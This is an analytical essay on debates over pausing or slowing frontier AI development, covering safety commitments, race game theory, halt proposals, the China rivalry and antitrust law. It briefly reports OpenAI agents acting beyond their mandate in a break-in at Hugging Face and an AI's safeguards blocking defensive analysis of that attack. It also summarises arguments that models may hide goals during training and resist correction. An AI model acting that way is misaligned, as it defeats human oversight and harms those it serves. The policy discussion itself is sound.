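The strongest criticism concerned trust. Thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thanked Anthropic for announcing in advance that it would not keep its earlier promises, but argued that people had relied on them. He wrote that breaking them had made future coordination harder among developers and between developers and governments. Some outsiders had concluded that no developer's safety commitments were worth anything.

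He describes the main change as being that Anthropic no longer promises to withhold potentially unsafe models if someone else has released one first. The text is looser, since it lets Anthropic continue even if no rival has released anything unsafe, as long as Anthropic lacks clear evidence of a lead and at least one competitor cannot show that it is safe.

Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic after it made the original commitments, had argued for the change. According to thezvi, he thinks the earlier strategy of specific commitments was a mistake and aspirational goals are better. His view addresses what Anthropic should do next, but not the complaint of someone who took a job there, or held back from criticising it, because of the old promise.

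In April, in response to readers, Anthropic (2026) added that it remained free to pause whenever it thought appropriate, even where the policy did not require it. In version 3.4 it goes slightly further, saying it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix does not cover. Anthropic used this freedom in November, when it paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A company with this freedom may well pause, but nobody can hold it to doing so unless it has promised to.

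Amodei promised that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely, and he did not make this conditional on what rivals do. The promise is hard to reconcile with the marginal risk procedure, which would let Anthropic judge the industry's risk to be high and still continue. The two are compatible only if he meant that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that safe development was impossible in principle, not merely that current models were unsafe.

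### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind treat careless rivals

The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, released in April 2025, added a clause that lets the company lower its requirements in an area where another developer has released a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, stay more protective than the other developer, and share information to support this.

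Google DeepMind had put a broader condition into its Frontier Safety Framework that February. DeepMind described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, which would protect society only if all the relevant companies provided similar protection. It said that whether it followed them might depend on whether others did. The clause doesn't specify any event that would release DeepMind from its safeguards, so an outsider would struggle to tell when the company had used it.

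OpenAI's version is easier to check because it depends on another company acting first and requires a public announcement. It also keeps a minimum, but that minimum depends on the least careful rival. If that rival has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could remain "more protective" with weak ones. The requirement not to increase overall risk matters more, and OpenAI itself judges whether it meets that requirement.

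OpenAI's clause can loosen its obligations when a rival behaves badly, while Anthropic's clause obliges it to delay when it is ahead or its rivals behave well. If the race were close and one rival were careless, OpenAI would have to justify lowering its safeguards. Anthropic would have to justify continuing, but only in a Risk Report.

### Dilemma or assurance

Whether a conditional promise can work depends on what each company wants. Game theorists use two simple models for this, in which a developer and its rival each choose between restraint and racing. The numbers below are the developer's ranking of the outcomes, with 4 as the best. The rival ranks its own outcomes the same way.

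| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3 | 4 |
| The developer races alone | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| The developer restrains alone | 1 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each developer does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and get a payoff of 2, although both could have had 3 by holding back. Trust does not help, because a developer gains by racing even when it is certain that its rival will hold back. For both to hold back, something has to change the payoffs, such as a law with penalties.

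In the assurance game, each developer prefers to restrain if the other does. If both restrain or both race, neither gains by changing course alone, so the outcome depends on how confident each is that the other will restrain. If the numbers measure how much a developer values each outcome, it should restrain when it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do so. If being left behind is worth −4 instead of 1, it needs to be about 86% sure. A company that fears losing the lead can therefore race even though it would prefer that everyone slowed down.

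Anthropic's statements in June 2026 describe an assurance game. Lawfare quotes the company as expecting to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Anthropic wanted several well-resourced companies, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* reported that it also wanted rules for starting and ending the pause.

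By November the preference was less clear. Amodei called a pause undesirable partly because of AI's benefits and partly because he thinks safe development is possible, and both reasons would still hold if everyone joined. Thezvi therefore wants him to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if all the relevant parties joined, and suspects Amodei would still say no. If so, better verification could make Anthropic willing to join a slowdown but not an indefinite pause.

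A binding promise to match a rival can help even in a prisoner's dilemma. If the rival knows that the developer will hold back only if the rival does too, it can no longer race alone and has to choose between mutual restraint, worth 3, and mutual racing, worth 2. But the promise works only if the developer can see what the rival does. Quartz (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" and that a company which secretly continued could inherit the lead.

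Conditional promises can also fail when everyone is honest. If each company waits for the others to slow down first, all of them keep racing without breaking a promise. To avoid this, they have to agree on a starting date, or one of them has to move first. Lifland's plan is still conditional, but it begins with the pause, partly to show China that the offer is serious. He would resume development only if negotiations fail and China seems determined to race regardless.

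### What makes cooperation more likely

Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that competition can lead companies to invest less in safety than is good for society, but that the problem need not be a prisoner's dilemma. They wrote that a company is more likely to cooperate if it trusts others to cooperate, gains more from mutual cooperation, loses less by cooperating alone, gains less by exploiting others' restraint, and has more to lose if nobody cooperates.

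In the assurance game, trust is the developer's estimate of how likely its rival is to hold back, and the other four factors are the values of the four outcomes. The list shows that verification is only one way to encourage restraint. A government that bought only from companies meeting a safety standard would reduce what a developer gains by racing while its rival holds back. Sharing the results of safety research could reduce what a developer loses by holding back.

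It also shows exactly where thezvi's complaint about trust applies. By withdrawing one promise, Anthropic may have made rivals less willing to believe its next one, which would increase the chance that both sides race. Version 3.0 could reduce that chance if rivals find modest promises more believable. Nobody seems to have measured either effect.

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2022), by The Anh Han, Tom Lenaerts, Francisco Santos and Luís Moniz Pereira, models developers who can choose to make a binding agreement to act safely, with punishment by their peers or an institution if they break it. This arrangement produced socially beneficial outcomes in the short races studied, while punishing all risk-taking sometimes prevented useful innovation. The good outcomes depend heavily on the punishment, and the rival-dependent clauses of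 Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind contain no equivalent penalty.

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman applied similar reasoning to states in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025). They argue that the beliefs that might lead a country to race for superintelligence also imply that the race would be extremely dangerous for it. They see the race as a trust dilemma, also called an assurance game.

### Racing to the precipice

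In the simple games, safety is a yes-or-no choice. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman let it vary by degree in *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some capability and chooses a safety level from 0, which means certain disaster if it wins, to 1, which means no disaster. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins.

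The teams also differ in how much they mind losing, which the authors call enmity. It ranges from 0, where a team is as happy with a rival's safe victory as with its own, to 1, where it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

When every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader can set its safety level as high as its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1, without being overtaken. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity at 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. If it were any more careful, the runner-up would cut its own safety and overtake. If enmity is 0.5 instead, the runner-up has more reason to let a careful rival win than to overtake it dangerously, so the leader can choose 0.4 and the chance of disaster falls to 60%.

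Anthropic's promise for when it is in the lead resembles the first case. The company will use its lead for safety, but it no longer has to delay once the lead is gone. In the model, though, a leader can sometimes be more cautious than its lead alone would allow, as long as its rivals also fear a disaster.

The paper's main result is that more teams and more enmity between them can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. More surprisingly, the danger can also increase when teams know more about their own and one another's capabilities, because a team that knows the race is close also knows it could win by cutting safety.

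The information in the model concerns the teams' capability, so the model gives a reason to be careful about publishing exactly how close competitors are. It does not show that outside evaluators would create danger by verifying safeguards, because the teams in it cannot make conditional promises or check one another's safety work.

Later work has qualified the result. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager found that states compete less when they discover they are far apart in capability, and race harder when they discover they are close. In their model, the risk is lower when everyone's capabilities are public than when each state knows only its own, except when a small lead is very likely to decide the race.

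### A worked example

In a hypothetical example with invented probabilities, two developers are equally likely to build a powerful model first, and only the first model matters. A fast developer causes a disaster with probability 20% and a careful one with probability 5%.

If both developers are fast, the risk is 20%. If one becomes careful, the risk is 5% when it arrives first, but its chance of arriving first falls from 50% to 30%. The total risk still falls, to 0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 20%, or 15.5%, even though the more dangerous rival is now more likely to arrive first.

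The result changes if both models are dangerous regardless of which developer finishes first. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 36% when both developers are fast (1 − 0.8 × 0.8) and 24% when one is careful (1 − 0.95 × 0.8). The table also includes the case in which one developer stops and its rival continues.

| One developer's choice | Risk if only the first model matters | Risk if both models matter |
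|---|---|---|
| Stays fast | 20% | 36% |
| Becomes careful | 15.5% | 24% |
| Stops | 20% | 20% |

If only the first model built affects the risk, stopping gives up the chance that a careful developer will build it, which is the best argument here for staying in the race. Loss of control to the first superintelligent system is closer to this case. If both developers' models affect the risk, as is often closer to the truth for misuse of publicly available models, stopping is the safest choice because it removes one of the two sources of danger.

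Even when only the first model matters, however, stopping leaves the risk at 20%, the same as racing. The claim that a lone stop makes the world less safe therefore requires a further assumption, such as that the rival reacts by becoming more reckless. If one developer is careful and its rival's risk rises above about 26.4%, the total exceeds the original 20% and the gain from care is lost. But a rival that felt less pressure might slow down, which would increase the gain.

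Suppose instead that the developer was already safer than its rival, with a risk of 10% when fast, compared with the rival's 20%. The total risk would be 15% if the developer stayed fast, 15.5% if it became careful and 20% if it stopped. Anthropic's argument depends on this situation, in which a company is so much safer than its competitors that its speed protects the public. Many developers could believe this about themselves, but they cannot all be right. Version 3.0 does not estimate the difference in risk between Anthropic and its competitors.

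Making only one model safer helps less if both would fail for the same reason rather than independently. Marginal risk arguments rest on the idea that a criminal who can get what he needs from a rival's unguarded model gains little from a second one. But the second model can still add substantial risk if the two offer different dangerous abilities or one is much easier to obtain.

The example also assumes that the careful developer gets safer only through its own precautions and that nobody learns anything while it waits. These figures understate the value of restraint if a delay lets researchers solve problems that affect every model, and overstate it if, as Anthropic fears, the company that slows down loses the money, staff or computing power it needs for safety research.

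## The case for stopping frontier development altogether

Some critics think companies should stop building more capable AI systems until someone can show that it is safe to continue, or until the public broadly agrees to go on. They argue that nobody knows how to control AI far more capable than people, and that competing companies will not stop in time. They think even a slowdown binding on every developer would be too little, because reaching the same point more slowly does not remove the danger.

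### From a six-month pause to a prohibition

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale technological risks, published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its main demand was that all AI labs stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary of a later bill, quotes this demand. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange the pause quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, but no leading developer stopped. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, founded xAI the same year.

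Amodei says a pause "made little sense" in 2023, because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any serious degree. He compares studying their alignment to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He says this objection no longer applies because he thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models about what goes wrong. Researchers could still study those models if development stopped now.

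The institute's October 2025 statement on superintelligence was much shorter and asked for more. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The prohibition would last until both conditions were met, rather than for a fixed period such as six months. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed the statement.

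### Whether anyone could control a superintelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), did not sign the 2023 letter because he thought it asked for too little. He and Nate Soares, the institute's president, gave their full argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They begin with training, which adjusts a model's weights until its outputs score well. Engineers do not write the model's goals into it, and many different goals could produce the same scores. They compare this to evolution, which favoured people who liked energy-rich food. Those people's descendants invented calorie-free sweeteners. A model could likewise acquire a goal that leads it to behave well during training but differently once it has more options.

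An AI can reach most goals more easily if it has more resources and is not switched off. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore expect a superintelligence to resist correction, and to succeed. They also think ordinary testing cannot solve the problem, because developers can learn from a weak model's failures only if people survive them, and the first system able to overpower humanity has to work on the first attempt.

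Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with Amodei largely about whether lessons from weaker models apply to stronger ones. He thinks they do, so he expects an extra year or two of alignment work to help a lot. The break-in at Hugging Face gives each side some support. OpenAI's agents did things nobody had asked them to do, but people also found out, stopped them and studied the records. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a more capable system might leave no one able to do that.

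Someone can favour a halt without being nearly certain of disaster. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* reports that in 2025 Amodei suggested a 25% chance of disastrous outcomes. A person who accepts a figure like that, and thinks a halt would substantially reduce the risk, could reasonably give up years of AI's benefits. Amodei rejects that trade because he thinks careful development can reduce the risk enough.

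### Whether companies will stop, and whether slowing is enough

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who in September 2026 introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, base much of their case on the companies' own statements. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office, notes that Meta had said it would "stop development" and OpenAI that it would "halt further development" if their technology went beyond what they could operate safely. It also cites Anthropic's old promise to pause, and concludes that none of the three companies had taken meaningful steps to keep its word.

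That was too harsh even at the time, since OpenAI had interrupted its frontier training in August. Later in September, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. According to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*, a company spokesperson replied that OpenAI had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. But OpenAI decides when those safeguards are good enough, and Casar objects to that arrangement. In Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), he said that relying on voluntary commitments, based on a company's own tolerance for risk, "is not how this works in any other industry".

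Sanders compares pacing to easing off the accelerator while driving towards a cliff. According to Common Dreams, Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, said Amodei's November proposals would let the industry get dangerously close to full recursive self-improvement. He added that nothing in them would stop progress from accelerating dramatically.

Amodei thinks the size of the danger, unlike the position of a cliff, depends on how much safety work gets done first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that uncontrollable systems are three years away at the present pace, so halving the pace gives researchers six. That is enough if they need five years to learn how to control such systems, but if they need ten, the slowdown postpones the disaster by three years and the critics are right. Lifland demands a pause because he believes the work will take many years. A halt doesn't require anyone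 to know beforehand how long the work will take, but it could continue long after the danger had become manageable.

### What each proposal would prohibit

Supporters of a halt have pursued it in several ways. MIRI researchers drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Sanders and Casar want a federal law. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits asked a San Francisco court for an order against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division.

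| Proposal | What it would prohibit | Who would enforce it | What would end the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 letter | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | The labs themselves, or governments if the labs failed to act | The passing of at least six months |
| 2025 statement | Developing superintelligence | Not specified | Scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Unmonitored computing power above about eight of the best 2024 AI chips, and research into more efficient AI | Treaty states, by military force if necessary | No fixed date or test; they want a reliable way to align superintelligence first |
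| MIRI's draft treaty | Training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and research leading towards superintelligence | A coalition led by the United States and China | A judgement that development can go on without catastrophic risk |
| Sanders and Casar's pause | Training or modifying systems above 10²⁵ operations, and deploying unreleased ones | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | A fully staffed department with safety rules in place |
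| Sanders and Casar's ban | Superintelligence, and systems with certain warning signs of it | The same department | Nothing; the ban is permanent |
| 2026 lawsuit | Any system more capable than the defendant's current best | A California court | Effective guardrails, or a later court order |

Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* says his bill would let a new department order companies to disconnect dangerous systems from the internet or disable them, and that companies could lose their authorisation to operate. Decision-makers who recklessly broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison. The bill's pause would begin before the department was fully staffed, so prosecutors and courts would presumably have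 to enforce it at first.

The pause would end once the department was ready, even if researchers had made no progress on control. After that, safety would depend on the department's rules and on the permanent ban. Yudkowsky and Soares would hardly accept a working regulator as a substitute for solving the control problem.

The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reported that both versions of the bill were still in committee. Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, according to HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*, and one of the House sponsors, Yassamin Ansari, wants the new majority to take up the pause on its first day. The sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill in January, when the current Congress ends. President Trump opposes such controls. Phillips (2026), in *Call Me A Radical*, reported that Sanders called AI a "national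 emergency" in the Senate on 2 December.

The plaintiffs base their lawsuit on existing law. They rely on California's statute against unfair business practices and argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance. They also cite a state law that stops a developer from escaping liability by saying that its AI acted autonomously. They want an order forbidding each defendant to develop or deploy anything more capable than its own best current model, according to *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026). The plaintiffs still have to prove the complaint's allegation that the companies have "no reliable method" of control.

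Even if the plaintiffs win, such an order would have gaps. Each company would get a different ceiling, so the leader would keep its lead while the others could still try to catch up with their own best models. Companies outside the case, such as Amazon, would be free to continue. On 1 December, Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, announced Ergo, a model that anyone can download and modify.

By November the Alliance for Secure AI was one of the plaintiffs asking a court for a freeze. Two months earlier, when Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, the Alliance's Brendan Steinhauser had praised them for taking superintelligence seriously but said that a "more measured approach" was necessary.

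### Banning a capability or capping computing power

A ban on a capability targets what people fear, but somebody has to define and measure that capability. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar from early September, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Some would say existing models already meet that definition. The version introduced later that month covers systems that surpass people across most fields, which is a higher bar.

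The ban on systems that show warning signs is broader. Roll Call lists the ability to deceive people, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to modify the system's own functions. HK01 adds unauthorised cyberattacks and recursive self-improvement. After the Hugging Face break-in, a regulator could argue that some models already in use must be withdrawn.

Developers also cannot measure a capability reliably until they have trained the model, so a company may break the ban before anyone knows. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, Lifland's organisation, argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine how dangerous a model could become. They fear that approving models case by case would let companies continue dangerously "with a stamp of approval". They were criticising Amodei's plan, but any capability ban has the same measurement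 problem.

A cap on computing power is easier to apply because a developer can estimate the total before training starts. For the usual kind of language model, the number of operations is roughly six times the number of parameters (adjustable weights) multiplied by the number of tokens in the training data. In models that use only some of their parameters for each token, only the active ones count. Phillips gives Ergo 55 billion active parameters, so pretraining it would reach the bill's threshold of 10²⁵ operations at about 30 trillion tokens:

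6 × (55 × 10⁹) × (30 × 10¹²) ≈ 10²⁵

That threshold is low by present standards. Epoch AI, a research group, has estimated that OpenAI used about twice as many operations as the threshold allows to train GPT-4. MIRI's limit is a tenth of the threshold.

Computing power is only a rough guide to danger, which is the weakness of a cap. If better methods halve the computing power needed for a given ability each year, then after three years a training run of 1.25 × 10²⁴ operations will produce what once took 10²⁵. The bill would let the head of the department adjust the threshold annually. MIRI would also restrict research that makes training more efficient, which would intrude far more on ordinary science.

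A cap on training does not stop companies from accumulating chips either, so capabilities could jump when the cap ends. In March 2026, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a bill that would instead halt the construction of AI data centres until there were safeguards for the public, workers and electricity prices (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*). The bill would limit the growth of computing power, but companies could keep training models in their existing data centres.

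### Whether a halt is feasible

Amodei calls a halt infeasible, and much of that objection depends on whether countries could check on one another. Anthropic warns that training runs could be hidden, and supporters of a halt reply that inspectors should look for the chips. Very few companies can make the most advanced chips, and frontier training takes thousands of them in buildings that use enormous amounts of electricity.

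The arithmetic supports this approach. An Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, performs about 400 trillion useful operations per second in training. Ten thousand of them would reach 10²⁵ operations in about a month, while eight would need about 99 years. MIRI's draft would therefore require monitoring of every cluster larger than 16 H100s and have inspectors verify how its owners use it.

Research is harder to police because a small team can improve an algorithm with little equipment. MIRI's researchers admit that advances in AI methods could undermine their proposed treaty and that the political will for it does not yet exist. *We're Not Ready*, an older forum post, warned that campaigning for a pause might produce only a partial one, in which some countries stop and researchers move to those that don't.

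### Whether a company should stop alone

Supporters of a global halt disagree about what to ask of companies in the meantime. The blogger Scott Alexander would like a worldwide pause but thinks it probably won't happen. According to thezvi's summary in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander worries that urging careful companies to stop, and their employees to quit, would make a good outcome less likely if the race continued without them. Thezvi replies that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to carry on.

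In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) defends a more limited version, in which one company would stop its frontier training on its own terms, move the staff to alignment and product work, and resume if nobody followed. The company would lose some time but keep its workforce and business. Irving also disputes that a conditional agreement is always easier to get than a pause. To act on such an agreement, a company has to interpret ambiguous evidence about its rivals, and he thinks companies seldom act on such evidence.

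### Whether Amodei would accept a worldwide halt

A halt that included every country would remove Amodei's fear that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, but not his other objections. Alexander, and later thezvi, have asked him whether those other objections would be enough for him to oppose such a halt.

Amodei's closest answer appears in the text of the data-centre bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, which quotes him as saying in 2026 that he would be "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow AI development if other countries slowed down too. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind went further, according to the same passage, and would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies had also paused. In November Amodei again rejected stopping or pausing, without saying whether he would change his mind if everyone took part.

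## The case against an industry-wide slowdown

Not all opponents of an industry-wide slowdown want AI companies to race. Some object that a slowdown would bind American companies but not Chinese ones, and others distrust any pace that the leading companies set together. Most were responding to Amodei's first pacing essay, of 12 September 2026.

### The race with China

President Trump rejected the idea within days, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto reported. David Sacks, who advised Trump on AI at the White House until March 2026, has argued this in more detail. On 14 September he told CBS News that China would "race ahead" if America paused all development, according to Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*. In August he had opposed mandatory testing before release for the same reason. He expected models to queue for approval, as new drugs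 do for years, and Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes him as saying "China's gonna win if we do this".

This reasoning depends on the beliefs that the first country to build very powerful AI gains an advantage others cannot undo, and that Chinese developers would not slow down in return. If both are true, an American slowdown does not stop dangerous AI from being built, and it makes a Chinese developer more likely to build it.

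Sacks was arguing against a pause, which Amodei had not proposed. But a slower pace would also let foreign competitors catch up somewhat, and how much that matters depends on how far ahead American companies are.

Estimates of the American lead seem to conflict. In November Amodei wrote that American frontier developers were rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Freedom Bunker, a website that republishes news and commentary, contrasted this with a much smaller gap on the Respan Index, a ranking of AI models. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published on 4 November, scored only 0.6 points below GPT-6 Astra.

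Amodei was estimating time, while the index compares the scores of published models. Converting 0.6 points into months requires knowing how fast the scores rise. Astra was already two months old when Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared, and OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly have far more capable unreleased models. A Chinese model could therefore nearly match a published American one while its maker remained months behind the best American work. Amodei's phrase "rarely more than" also allows for a lead of only two or three months.

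In *An open letter to David Sacks*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus agreed in July that China was closing the gap but denied that too much American regulation was the cause. The gap had already narrowed before any company slowed down, but a slowdown could make it narrow faster.

### Export controls and the Chinese reaction

Amodei accepts that a slowdown must not let China overtake America, so he wants to combine it with measures that hold China back. According to The Indian Express, these include limits on exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and action against smuggling and remote use of data centres abroad. He also wants protection against two cheaper ways of catching up, which are stealing a model's weights and distillation (training a model on the answers of a better one). He argues that widening the American lead over three to five years could leave both countries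 more room to negotiate limits later.

The weak point of this plan is its timing. A slowdown would start to use up the American lead at once, while chip controls might take years to add to it. Protection against theft could help sooner. It would also matter more during a slowdown, since a thief who copies the weights of the best model gains years of work in a day. Copiers would gain less from distillation if American frontier models improved more slowly.

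Sacks's position on chips is in tension with his warning about China. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* described him as a vocal proponent of loosening the controls on selling powerful chips to China. Anyone who opposes a slowdown to preserve America's lead also has a reason to keep the chips that sustain it from China, though Sacks may think the sales serve America in other ways.

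The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* compares Amodei's plan with a model of a two-player race, developed by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. The players' choices depend on the gap between them, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control, and doubt about whether the prize exists. Depending on these values, both players may pause or both may race. Sometimes each would rather pause but fears that its rival will not, as in the assurance game. The leader may also pause while the follower races to overtake it, which is the outcome Sacks predicts.

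In the model, the follower stops sprinting when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when its chip supply falls. The newspaper therefore objects that Amodei spent three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing. It also points out that a winner-takes-all belief like Trump's leaves the least room for an agreement.

According to Alberto, the state-run Global Times called the essay an attempt to curb China's AI "through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies" and to exclude China from global AI governance. One newspaper's reaction does not establish what the Chinese government would accept, and the two governments agreed later that month to open a channel for AI incidents. Still, export controls give China a reason to suspect that an offer of a joint slowdown is a trick to keep it behind.

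### The charge of forming a cartel

Some critics worry more about competition within America. If the leading companies agree on a pace, none has to fear another pulling ahead, so they can all spend less on training. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* made this argument in October 2026. It compared pacing with American railway cartels, which lobbied for published rates because these exposed any member that secretly undercut the others. Embedded evaluators could likewise expose a company that broke an agreement to slow down.

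Like Tech Trenches, the magazine expects new rules to burden newcomers most. According to Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?*, the investor Michael Burry called the slowdown "self-serving" because competitors were catching up fast. Since October 2025, Sacks has accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, said in November that Amodei had written pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could shut it down.

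Freedom Bunker also attributes the cartel charge to Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, but he did not use the word "cartel" in his post of 15 September. He wrote there that a good future depends on "the right balance of power" (Zuckerberg, 2026). According to *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (Mathur, 2026), he had argued in an August essay that a handful of companies, institutions or governments should not hold most of the power and benefits of AI.

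The critics have a good case on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. A developer can promise a waiting period for its own research, but not on behalf of everyone who downloads the model. Measures against distillation could also hurt American companies. *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026), from ChinaTechNews.com, reports Sacks's July warning that treating Chinese open models as stolen property would discourage Americans from building on them. He named Thinking Machines and Cursor as American companies that had built on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5.

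Open models can also help with safety. The American Conservative notes that Hugging Face used the open model GLM to analyse the attack by OpenAI's agents, because the safeguards on Anthropic's models blocked the work.

In August, Amodei answered the charge of regulatory capture in a post reproduced by the newsletter The Code. He said that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow the leading companies and help smaller ones. California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported, exempts companies below a $500 million threshold. He also wants pacing to restrain only the very best models and leave those behind free to catch up.

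A cartel has to keep competitors out, and a slowdown of that kind would do this poorly. Sacks claims both that pacing protects Anthropic from competition and that it lets Chinese competitors catch up. These claims are consistent only if the rules would burden American challengers but not Chinese ones, as they might once a challenger reached the frontier. The leading developers might also welcome a slowdown because it would let them spend less, whatever happened to everyone else.

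### What competitors may lawfully agree

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US antitrust law, forbids agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. But they condemn a few kinds of agreement regardless of the reasons for them, including agreements to fix prices or limit output. Companies that agree to pause are agreeing not to develop or release products for a time, so a court might well treat the pause as a limit on output.

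Safety might not be a defence even if a court did weigh benefits against harms. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would make engineers' work dangerous to the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks from AI, but a company that tested this would risk years of litigation and triple damages.

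He applies the law to a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under this scheme, when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses and notifies the other developers, who stop work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. Stronger commitments carry more legal risk. The table combines his analysis with Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, which discusses sharing technical warnings.

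| What the companies do | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each decides alone whether to pause | Little, because there is no agreement |
| They share technical details of attacks and defences | Little, if they leave out prices, output and business plans |
| Each hires the same auditor, whose tests trigger pauses | Doubtful, but easier to defend than a direct agreement |
| They agree with one another to pause development | High, and possibly illegal whatever the reason |
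| They all obey a law that requires a pause | Little, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

Rivals will trust a conditional commitment only if it includes notification, verification and some penalty for cheating, but Felstead points out that these features also help to prove that an agreement exists.

Four consumers have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies agreed to slow AI down. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reported on 20 September that the complaint relies on public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said OpenAI would not wait for one. The plaintiffs will have to show an agreement, and several executives endorsing the same idea may not amount to one.

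Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver" for "certain kinds of safety conversations", but the companies' requests seem to have gone further. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow development together. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, replied that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning a way for big companies to keep challengers out. In October, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request "a ruse".

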